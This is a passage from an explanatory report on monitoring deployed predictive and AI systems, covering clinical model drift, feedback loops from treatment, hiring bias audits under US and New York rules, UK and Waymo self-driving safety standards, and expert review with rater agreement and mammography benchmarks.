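Agreement at one site began at about 72% and stayed stable. At the other, the study's fitted trend rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. The readers at the stable site were mostly experienced radiographers working in dedicated sessions, while those at the other site were senior trainee radiologists who did the task around clinical duties and on-call work.

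The rise may reflect automation bias, but the readers may equally have learned when to trust the tool. A hospital could tell which by including X-rays on which experts had already found the tool wrong. The trend is also based on very few readers. One reader at the second site drifted towards more agreement and another towards less, and neither crossed the limits on their own chart.

### Live models followed over time

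Few published studies check a live model's predictions against outcomes over a long period. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) found few reports of practical experience with monitoring. Their team has released 17 algorithms into radiology practice at the Mayo Clinic since 2019.

*From prediction to practice* studied a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. From February 2022 to March 2023, the hospital ran it in a silent test, in which the model made predictions but staff did not act on them. Its AUC on 5,882 appointments was 0.61, down from 0.65 on the earlier validation data, a loss of about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. A single AUC for the whole 13 months does not show whether the decline was gradual or sudden.

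Changes in the hospital's records may explain part of the decline. The model's most useful input was the stated reason for the appointment. Between 2015 and 2019, about 13–15% of appointments had "None Given" in that field, but only 5–6% did by the time the hospital began to act on the predictions, so better record-keeping may have made the model perform worse. Prostate appointments also grew from 2–3% of the total in the training years to 5% during the test.

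The performance of a live model that predicts death after surgery declined less. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a statistically significant but modest fall in its AUC. The passage of time may not be the only cause of this fall, because the developers trained the original model on inpatients and outpatients, while the live test covered only inpatients.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examines a risk score used across the US Veterans Health Administration. It reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has called for monitoring that identifies why a model's performance has declined, so that hospitals don't retire a model they could have repaired.

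Some outcomes also take a long time to observe. For a model that predicts survival at 30 days, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring how well it predicts survival at five days. This gives an earlier warning but could miss a decline in performance that affects only predictions of later deaths.

### When treatment changes the outcome

In the silent MRI test, the predictions could not influence whether patients turned up. Once staff act on a model's predictions, they may prevent the predicted outcome, which can make a correct prediction look like a mistake. This is called confounding by treatment.

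Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Its positive predictive value, also called precision, is 40%. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 20 of the 40 deteriorations. The records now contain 20 deteriorations among the 100 flagged patients, so the measured precision is 20%, although the model is unchanged. A hospital that set a minimum precision of 30% would raise an alarm about the model, even though its flags helped doctors prevent 20 deteriorations.

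Confounding can also hide problems. If doctors stopped trusting the model and ignored its flags, all 40 at-risk patients would deteriorate and measured precision would rise back to 40%, so the dashboard would show an improvement while patients were worse off. If instead the model got worse, so that only 30 of its 100 flagged patients were at risk, and treatment prevented only ten deteriorations, measured precision would stay at 20% and would not trigger an alert.

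Measured sensitivity is also too low. If another ten patients deteriorate without a flag, the model's true sensitivity is 40 out of 50, or 80%, but the sensitivity calculated from the records is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that the share of unflagged patients who stay well is not distorted, provided the model influences treatment only through its flags. In their simulations, when a model raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity and precision were about 40% and 65% below their true values.

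Treatment can also make a model look better than it is. In the evaluation of Epic's second version, patients counted as having sepsis only if they had signs of organ failure and their doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts doctors to take those steps can therefore help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues found somewhat reassuring evidence that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old version, so their earlier rates may have been distorted in the same way.

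### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients and measure its performance on them. Ansari and colleagues object that this could put patients at risk once the model has become part of standard care. In the example above, the hospital would need to withhold flags for about 142 patients to detect a fall in precision from 40% to 30%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. If precision were still 40%, about 28 of those patients would deteriorate when treatment could have prevented it.

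In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues monitor only the patients whom doctors chose not to treat, so they do not have to withhold anything. Treatment has not altered these patients' outcomes, but most of them are at low risk, so the model's overall error rate for them does not represent its error rate for all patients. The method therefore compares patients with the same predicted risk. For example, it checks whether the share who deteriorate has changed among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30%.

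The comparison is valid if doctors' choices depend only on the predicted risk and other recorded facts. It can also be valid if doctors use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose doctors treat the patients who look ill, so that 20% of the untreated patients deteriorate, whereas 30% of all patients would if no one were treated. If that ten-point gap does not change, a rise from 20% to 28% among untreated patients means that the underlying rate has also risen by eight points.

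The drawback is slower detection when doctors rely heavily on the model. If they treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, very few untreated high-risk patients remain. In simulations, a change concentrated among high-risk patients then took much longer to detect, but a change spread across both low and high risks did not. The simulations also included a shift in doctors' choices that masked the model's decline. When the two happened at the same time, the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%.

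Feng and colleagues tried the method on past records of surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart began to climb in May 2020 but did not raise an alarm until late that year. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and infection had affected many patients' health. The alarm could not show which of these was responsible.

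*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared six procedures in simulations of a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a prediction by booking a follow-up appointment. Each procedure monitored one of three things, using either ordinary records or data from an experiment that assigned appointments at random.

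| What the hospital monitors | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of correct predictions, positive and negative | Easy to interpret | Can miss a decline in one group of patients |
| The same shares within chosen subgroups | Can find a decline in those groups | Needs more data at the start, and works less well if the wrong groups are chosen |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme for any group | Usually the fastest in the simulations | Harder to interpret, and sensitive to small faults that were there from the start |

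The first two rows require the analyst to weight patients according to their chance of getting the treatment they got. If patients of a certain kind have a one-in-four chance of going without an appointment, each one who goes without counts four times. The analyst knows these chances in an experiment, but with ordinary records the hospital must estimate them in a separate study after launch, before monitoring can begin. It must also assume that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors, and that patients of every kind sometimes get an appointment and sometimes don't. An accurate model makes the last assumption less likely to hold, because doctors follow its advice more consistently.

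A naive chart that ignored treatment was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, partly because measured precision had already dropped when the model went live. In other settings it was among the slowest.

Random assignment did not always help either. It sped up detection when the model became less accurate for patients with appointments, who were less common in ordinary practice. When the change affected patients without appointments, ordinary records contained more of the relevant cases, so monitoring them detected the change sooner than running an experiment did.

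For this model, Feng and colleagues favoured checking ordinary records for overly extreme risks. This avoids both the experiment and the extra study but still depends on the records containing everything that influenced the doctors, which nobody can verify from the data.

Ansari and colleagues point out that these methods test whether performance has changed but do not measure by how much. They propose estimating how many bad outcomes the model's flags prevented and adding that number to the observed count. In the example, the hospital would add the 20 prevented deteriorations to the 20 observed ones and recover the true precision of 40%. The result is accurate only if the estimate of the treatment's effect is accurate. If the hospital thought treatment had prevented only ten deteriorations, it would calculate 30% and might suspect a fault. The method also handles only one prediction per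 patient, so it cannot be used for models like Epic's that update their scores every 15 minutes.

Another option is to change what the model predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes models that estimate a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. Ideally, developers would train these models on data from randomised trials. If they use ordinary patient records instead, they need to adjust for the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others.

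### How the chosen measure limits what monitoring can find

Even with complete and undistorted outcomes, a hospital will find only the faults that its chosen measure reflects. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicted which emergency patients a hospital would admit. The model was trained on patients from 2016 and 2017 and run on records from 2018 to 2023. Its AUC was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 over the next six years, so a team that monitored only the AUC would have seen no problem. But the average error in the predicted number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

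As in the X-ray experiments, the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, but a bed forecast adds up their probabilities. If a department saw 200 patients a day and every probability was 3.7 percentage points too high, the forecast would be 7.4 beds too high and the AUC would not change. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because a model's average prediction usually fits its own training data very closely.

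In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined the best-known case of a misleading measure, a score that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The score predicted patients' future healthcare costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

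Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic illness on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A predicted cost of $8,000 then corresponds to four illnesses in a white patient and five in a Black patient. The prediction is correct for both, so a team that compared predicted with actual costs would find no racial gap, even if it measured each group separately and had millions of records.

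Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap by comparing the health of patients who had the same score. They calculated that removing it would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as evidence of a documented failure.

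## Audits against legal standards: hiring and driving

Health systems that ranked patients by predicted cost could have chosen a better measure, but an organisation that must meet a legal standard has less choice because someone else set the benchmark. American hiring law includes a number that any employer can calculate quickly. British law on self-driving vehicles expresses its standard in words, so someone must decide what to count before a fleet can be compared with it.

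### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers in the United States from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court extended the ban to neutral practices that disproportionately exclude one group, whatever the employer intended. Lawyers call this disparate impact, or adverse impact. The power company had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test, neither of which had much to do with job performance.

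The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines on hiring tests that four federal agencies issued jointly in 1978. One of the four was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If a screening tool passes 60% of men and 45% of women to interview, the ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule.

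An employer that fails the ratio test has not necessarily broken the law. In the questions and answers that accompany the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, the agencies call the ratio a rule of thumb for finding serious discrepancies, not a legal definition of discrimination. An employer can defend a practice with adverse impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less adverse impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

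The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) applied this analysis to hiring software and warned employers that they could be liable for a tool that another company had designed. The commission removed the document from its website in January 2025.

### Where the ratio misleads

The four-fifths rule does not account for how many people applied. The last column of this table gives the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the tool treated men and women alike.

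| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | Fails | 66% |
| 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 | Fails | About 5% |
| 30,000 of 50,000 | 28,500 of 50,000 | 0.95 | Passes | Practically zero |

In the top row, an employer who drew ten names out of a hat would fail about two-thirds of the time, because only an even split of five men and five women passes. In the bottom row, the tool selects 60% of men and 57% of women, so 1,500 fewer women than men get an interview. That gap is almost ten standard deviations. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court indicated that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would be suspicious.

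The guidelines allow agencies to disregard a large difference that rests on small numbers, and to act on a smaller one that is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A dashboard that shows only a ratio and a red or green light doesn't give its users enough information to tell these cases apart. A safer display would add the numbers behind the ratio and a significance test, though someone would still have to judge whether three percentage points matter in practice.

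The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. If a background check clears 98% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.92 and the check passes easily. Yet it rejects 2% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants, a rate five times as high.

Pooling jobs or employers can do worse damage, because it can reverse the result. Suppose two employers use the same tool:

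| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 160 of 800 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 390 of 1,000 (39%) | 1.39 |

Women are selected at a lower rate than men at each employer, and the tool fails the rule at both. In the pooled figures, women have a much higher selection rate than men, because most women applied to the employer that selects a larger share of its applicants. An auditor who saw only the last row would report adverse impact against men. Pooling can also create a disparity when each employer selects men and women at the same rate but most women apply to the more selective one.

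A vendor's figures for all its customers are therefore weak evidence about any one of them. Calculating the ratio separately for each job and employer solves this but brings back the problem of small numbers. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, an employer needs about 136 men and 136 women to detect a difference between 60% and 45%, and many jobs attract fewer applicants than that.

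### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires regular audits that include the ratio. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, as in the federal rule. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample in place of the selection rate.

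Comparing how often each group scores above the median can understate the disparity in who gets selected. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve, with equal numbers of each, and women average a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55% of men and 45% of women will score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, it will take about 6.3% of the men and 3.7% of the women, for a ratio of 0.60. The published audit would show 0.82, even though the ratio for actual interviews was 0.60.

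The city set no pass mark, so an employer whose tool scores 0.60 can post the result and keep using it. The city's rules also let several employers share an audit based on their pooled data, as long as each has contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that auditors may exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, if they disclose it. The rules let the auditor decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for a company that sells auditing software, name impact ratios, demographic coverage and data reliability among the difficulties they met in automating these audits, in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

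Few employers posted the documents that the law requires. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers with no posted audit report did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools. Employers also decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in decisions for the law to apply. An outsider therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The 18 published audits are also a poor guide to hiring tools in general, because an employer with a bad result has an incentive to decide that the law does not cover its tool and leave the audit unpublished.

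The New York State Comptroller then audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post.

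The department had relied on complaints and had received two. The city's helpline correctly routed only three of the 12 test calls made by the Comptroller's staff. The main problem, which a better helpline would not have solved, was that applicants often do not know that software has screened them (Comptroller's notice, reposted on the local blog 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing. It has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

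### A change in the law with no change in the tool

New York took its ratio from federal guidelines that the federal government now wants to abolish. In June 2026 the Justice Department published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion the Office of Legal Counsel wrote for the EEOC's chair. The office concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results alone and so pressure employers to make decisions based on race.

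Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut. White firefighters had done better than others in a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination. An employer that monitors a hiring tool faces a similar risk if it responds to a bad ratio in the wrong way. The employer can replace the tool or drop a criterion that has nothing to do with the job, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids setting different pass marks by race or sex.

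The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only to uncover likely intentional discrimination. Courts would presume that tests and background checks are job-related. The person suing would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it. Statistics could still serve as one piece of evidence. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer with an adverse ratio is expected to carry out a validation study. The office criticises this requirement because the study needs 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the method.

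The EEOC's enforcement plan of the same month goes further in practice. Under it, the commission will neither start nor continue disparate impact lawsuits, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). In July the commission announced plans to rescind the guidelines, which would also end employers' duty to keep records for assessing a test's impact, as Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains. By October a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The existing rules stay in force until the commission completes the withdrawal.

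Congress has not repealed disparate impact, and neither the opinion nor the enforcement plan can do so. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place. The opinion does not address age discrimination, which falls under a different statute. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in May 2025 that applicants aged 40 and over could pursue as a group their claim that Workday's screening software disadvantaged them.

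In 2023, an employer whose hiring tool had a ratio of 0.75 risked an investigation by the EEOC. Today an employer with the same ratio faces little risk from the commission but can still face a private lawsuit, a state agency or New York's audit rules. A monitoring team that records only "pass" or "fail" will lose track of such changes, so it should keep the underlying counts and note which version of which rule it applied. Losing the record-keeping duty may matter more than losing the 80% figure, because an employer can choose another threshold later but cannot calculate any ratio for applicants whose race and sex it never recorded.

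### The careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that British roads are safer than they would be without them. The Act has no equivalent of the 80% figure. In 2025 the government said it intended to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

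The phrase "careful and competent driver" comes from criminal law. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and dangerously if it falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious. Magistrates and juries have applied this test for decades to one driver and one incident at a time, and have never had to decide how many collisions per million miles a careful and competent driver has.

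The legal standard of careful driving is higher than the average for human drivers, because that average includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A self-driving car that only matched the average would not meet the standard.

Under the Act, the company legally responsible for how a vehicle drives must make sure that it continues to drive safely and legally after approval. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Because this standard concerns a rate, nobody can check it on a single journey. Ministers must monitor how approved vehicles perform in general, compare this with the safety principles and publish reports. They can fine the company, order it to correct a fault, or suspend or withdraw approval.

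UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021 for automated lane-keeping, uses almost the same words in requiring the system to avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could have prevented. Manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents once the cars are on the road and report critical ones to the authority that approved the system. In January 2026 a UN working party approved the text of a broader regulation on automated driving, which has a similar standard and its own rules on monitoring vehicles in service.

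Regulation 157 also shows how to turn the words into numbers. For cases where another car cuts in, it describes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking takes a further 0.6 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 0.774 g (about three-quarters of the acceleration of gravity).

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car doing 40 km/h moves into its lane. The gap shrinks by 6.4 metres in the 1.15 seconds before the model driver brakes, and by another 3.6 metres before the two speeds match. The model driver therefore avoids a collision if the initial gap was more than about 10 metres. An automated car that hits the other car fails the standard if the cut-in was at 12 metres, but not if it was at 8 metres.

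This gives every manufacturer the same test, but the model driver only brakes. A good human driver might have noticed the other car drifting towards the line and slowed down earlier. A model like this also covers only the situations its designers described, so it cannot be used to judge a year of driving in ordinary city traffic.

### Robotaxis against human drivers

Analysts judge a whole fleet by comparing crash rates. The best data come from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The British standard does not apply in those cities, but Waymo announced in October 2025 that it planned to carry passengers in London.

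*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, and uses human driving in the same cities and on the same types of road as the benchmark. Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%, because the cars had only about two such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 13. The largest reduction was at junctions, where the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than with human drivers. By September 2025 Waymo had extended the comparison on its website to 127 million miles, with about 90% fewer serious crashes and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury.

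Most of the researchers work for Waymo. The crash reports are public because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to file them, but the mileage data comes from Waymo. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, so critics have focused on the figures for human drivers.

NHTSA researchers estimate that people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. To correct for this, an analyst divides the recorded injury-crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. If the robotaxi rate is 80% below the corrected human rate, it is 71% below the uncorrected one. The correction is reasonable because robotaxi companies have to report even minor injuries. However, it accounts for nine percentage points of the 80% reduction, and the 32% estimate comes from national surveys rather than from the cities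 where the robotaxis operate.

Counting crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for robotaxis can cause a larger error. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, so dividing crashes by the miles of all vehicles gives a human rate nearly half what it should be for comparison with a single robotaxi. Kusano and colleagues count crashed vehicles for both humans and robotaxis.

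Another difference, which is harder to correct for, is that a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can be hurt, while a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has none. If a robotaxi and an ordinary car have identical collisions, fewer of the robotaxi's will count as injury crashes. Fewer injuries benefit the public, but they don't show that the robotaxi drives better.

Insurance claims offer a check on some of these problems, because they depend partly on who was at fault. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) used records from the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, third parties made 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo than they would have against human drivers. Compared with drivers of new cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.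 Waymo staff took part in this study too, but the human baseline came from the insurer.

None of these baselines represents a careful and competent driver. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo came closer in 2022 by simulating 16 situations from fatal crashes in Arizona with a model driver who is sober and always watching the road. The model driver avoided 10 of the 16 collisions and Waymo's software avoided 12. A difference of two cases in a company's own simulation is much weaker evidence than the crash rates. Baselines that match the legal standard more closely are based on less real driving.

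### Who reports the crashes

Regulators get most of their information from the companies. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and in 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

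Crash reports can also satisfy the regulator but be of little use to anyone else. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Texas in June 2025, and in its early reports it withheld the descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information. Outsiders could count the crashes but not judge whether a careful driver would have avoided them.

In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. The rate of all reported crashes per million miles could therefore fall that month even if the cars drove as before. Comparisons based on injuries are less affected by this change, which is one reason to prefer them.

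### Why deaths are slow evidence

Deaths matter most and are hardest to hide, but they are too rare for a fleet's death rate to be measured quickly. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. Americans died on the road at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives m miles without a death, the rule of three puts a 95% upper limit of about 3/m on its death rate. To bring that limit below the human rate, the fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 × 100,000,000/1.09). At ten million miles a month, roughly Waymo's pace in the summer of 2025, that would take more than two years.

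Even a very safe fleet could fail this test. If robotaxis caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the expected number of deaths in 275 million miles would be 0.6, and the chance of none would be only 55%. After one death, the company would need about 435 million miles to reach the same conclusion. To detect a smaller reduction of 20%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, a fleet would have to drive about 13 billion miles, which would take 110 years at the same pace.

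The number of miles required also depends on the baseline. The US death rate rose to 1.26 per 100 million miles in 2023, and using that rate would reduce the requirement to about 240 million miles. Using a careful and competent driver as the baseline would raise it. For example, about 30% of American road deaths involve a drunk driver. If drunk drivers cover 1% of all miles, excluding those miles and deaths lowers the rate from 1.09 to 0.77 per 100 million miles, and the fleet then needs about 390 million miles without a death.

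Comparing robotaxi and human death rates also requires deciding which deaths to count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Human death rates include such crashes regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include them for robotaxis too. An assessment of whether the robotaxi drove carefully would exclude this crash.

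All these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver. Robotaxi companies update their software many times in two years, so early miles may be weak evidence of how the current version drives. If a company restarted the count after every major update, it would never reach 275 million miles.

### What injuries and near misses can stand in for

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's figures. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about 190 million miles for injuries, compared with 13 billion for deaths, which is why the published comparisons rely on injuries.

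An analyst who uses injury rates to draw conclusions about deaths has to assume that deaths fall in step with injuries. A fleet with 80% fewer injuries than human drivers would cause just as many deaths if each injury were five times as likely to be fatal. That is an extreme case, but a milder version is plausible. A robotaxi might avoid nearly all low-speed collisions in traffic and still fail to recognise a person lying in the road. Serious injuries are a better guide to deaths than injuries in general because the crashes that cause them are more like fatal crashes, though a fleet has fewer serious injuries to count.

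Near misses are more common still. Analysts may count every time a car brakes hard, or comes within a second or two of hitting something at its current speed. This relies on two uncertain assumptions, that a near miss is a crash that almost happened and that the ratio of near misses to crashes is the same for software as for people. A robotaxi that brakes sharply for a plastic bag adds to the count without being in danger itself, although the braking may endanger the car behind. A robotaxi that doesn't detect an obstacle won't brake for it, so this kind of fault may produce no near misses before the first crash. A company can test the link between near misses and crashes by checking whether the parts of its fleet with more near misses later have more crashes, but it needs enough crashes to compare.

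Obeying traffic law is part of the British standard in its own right, so violations count as evidence whether or not they predict crashes. In the autumn of 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that its bus cameras had recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Some violations came after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem, and in December the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a further software correction. The cars had hit no children, so the violations did not appear in any comparison of crash rates.

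## Reviews against professional norms: medicine, journalism and counselling

Only people who know the profession can judge whether a news summary gives enough context, or whether a reply to a distressed client is competent counselling. A monitoring team then has to turn their judgements into a number it can track over time. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's directorate of health, advises hospitals to record where an AI system's predictions differ from what happened to patients, and also to evaluate whether its recommendations fit clinical standards and professional guidelines.

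### From a sentence in a code to a failure rate

A review starts with written criteria. The ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA) requires psychologists to stay within the boundaries of their competence, but a reviewer can't apply that rule directly to a chat log. A usable criterion specifies a situation and the behaviour it calls for. For example, a criterion could require that when a user mentions self-harm, the reply gives the number of a crisis line and explains what the system cannot do.

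Practitioners then rate a random sample of outputs, preferably without knowing which system produced them. The raters need worked examples of each grade, because people differ on what counts as a serious fault.

Before reporting a failure rate, the team should measure how far the raters agree. Suppose two psychologists each mark five of the same 100 replies as failures, and give the same verdict on 92 of the 100. That sounds good, but they have only one failure in common. Each has marked four replies that the other passed. If both had marked five replies at random, they would still have agreed on 90.5 of them on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

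kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

The team also needs a rule for combining verdicts, and the choice of rule can affect the result more than the system's behaviour does. Suppose three raters judge a borderline reply independently, and each has a 30% chance of failing it. The reply fails 66% of the time if one vote is enough, 22% if a majority is needed, and 3% if all three must agree. English negligence law has long tended to be lenient. Under the *Bolam* test of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. A team that wants early warning of faults would choose a stricter rule.

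The method is still useful when raters disagree. Clearer examples can reduce disagreement, and if competent people still differ, the norm may be unsettled, which people should know before enforcing it. A change of raters is a bigger problem for monitoring, because a stricter panel makes the system look worse even if its behaviour has not changed. Having each new panel re-rate some old outputs would reveal this, just as Li's fixed items revealed changes in an AI judge.

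Someone must also decide whether to judge a system against what practitioners should do or what they actually do. Suppose a guideline tells doctors to check a blood test before renewing a certain drug, and doctors do so 60% of the time. A system that checks 80% of the time breaks the guideline in one case out of five, but follows it more often than the doctors do. British law holds self-driving vehicles to the standard of a careful driver rather than an average one, but most professions have not yet chosen between the two standards for AI.

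### Breast screening: norms that already have numbers

Radiologists who read screening mammograms have worked with numerical norms for decades. They recall a woman for more tests if her mammogram looks suspicious, and clinics track the share of women recalled and the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened.

For *Identifying Minimally Acceptable Interpretive Performance Criteria for Screening Mammography* (2010), Carney and colleagues asked ten expert radiologists when a colleague's figures should prompt extra training. The experts recommended it for a recall rate below 5% or above 12%, or for fewer than 2.5 cancers found per 1,000 women. They set limits on both measures because a radiologist could find nearly every cancer by recalling everyone. The recall rate also has a lower limit because a radiologist who recalls very few women may be missing cancers.

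*National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography* (Lehman and colleagues, 2017) found that American radiologists recalled 11.6% of women on average, and that almost half of the radiologists recalled more women than the experts recommended. The radiologists detected 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women, about twice the experts' minimum. An AI tool that recalled 12.5% of women would therefore fail the experts' norm, even though many working radiologists recall women at a similar rate.

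Detection and recall rates can also be used to assess AI. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women in Germany's screening programme, where radiologists could choose to read a mammogram with AI support. With AI support, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled 3.7% of women instead of 3.8%. Because the radiologists chose when to use the software, the researchers had to adjust for differences between the two groups of women.

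A recall rate of 3.7% meets European guidelines, which accept up to 7% at a woman's first screening and 5% at later ones, but it is suspiciously low by the American experts' norm. In Germany two radiologists read each mammogram and women attend every two years, while in the United States one radiologist usually reads it and many women attend every year. A deployer should therefore use the acceptable range for the kind of screening programme in which its software works.

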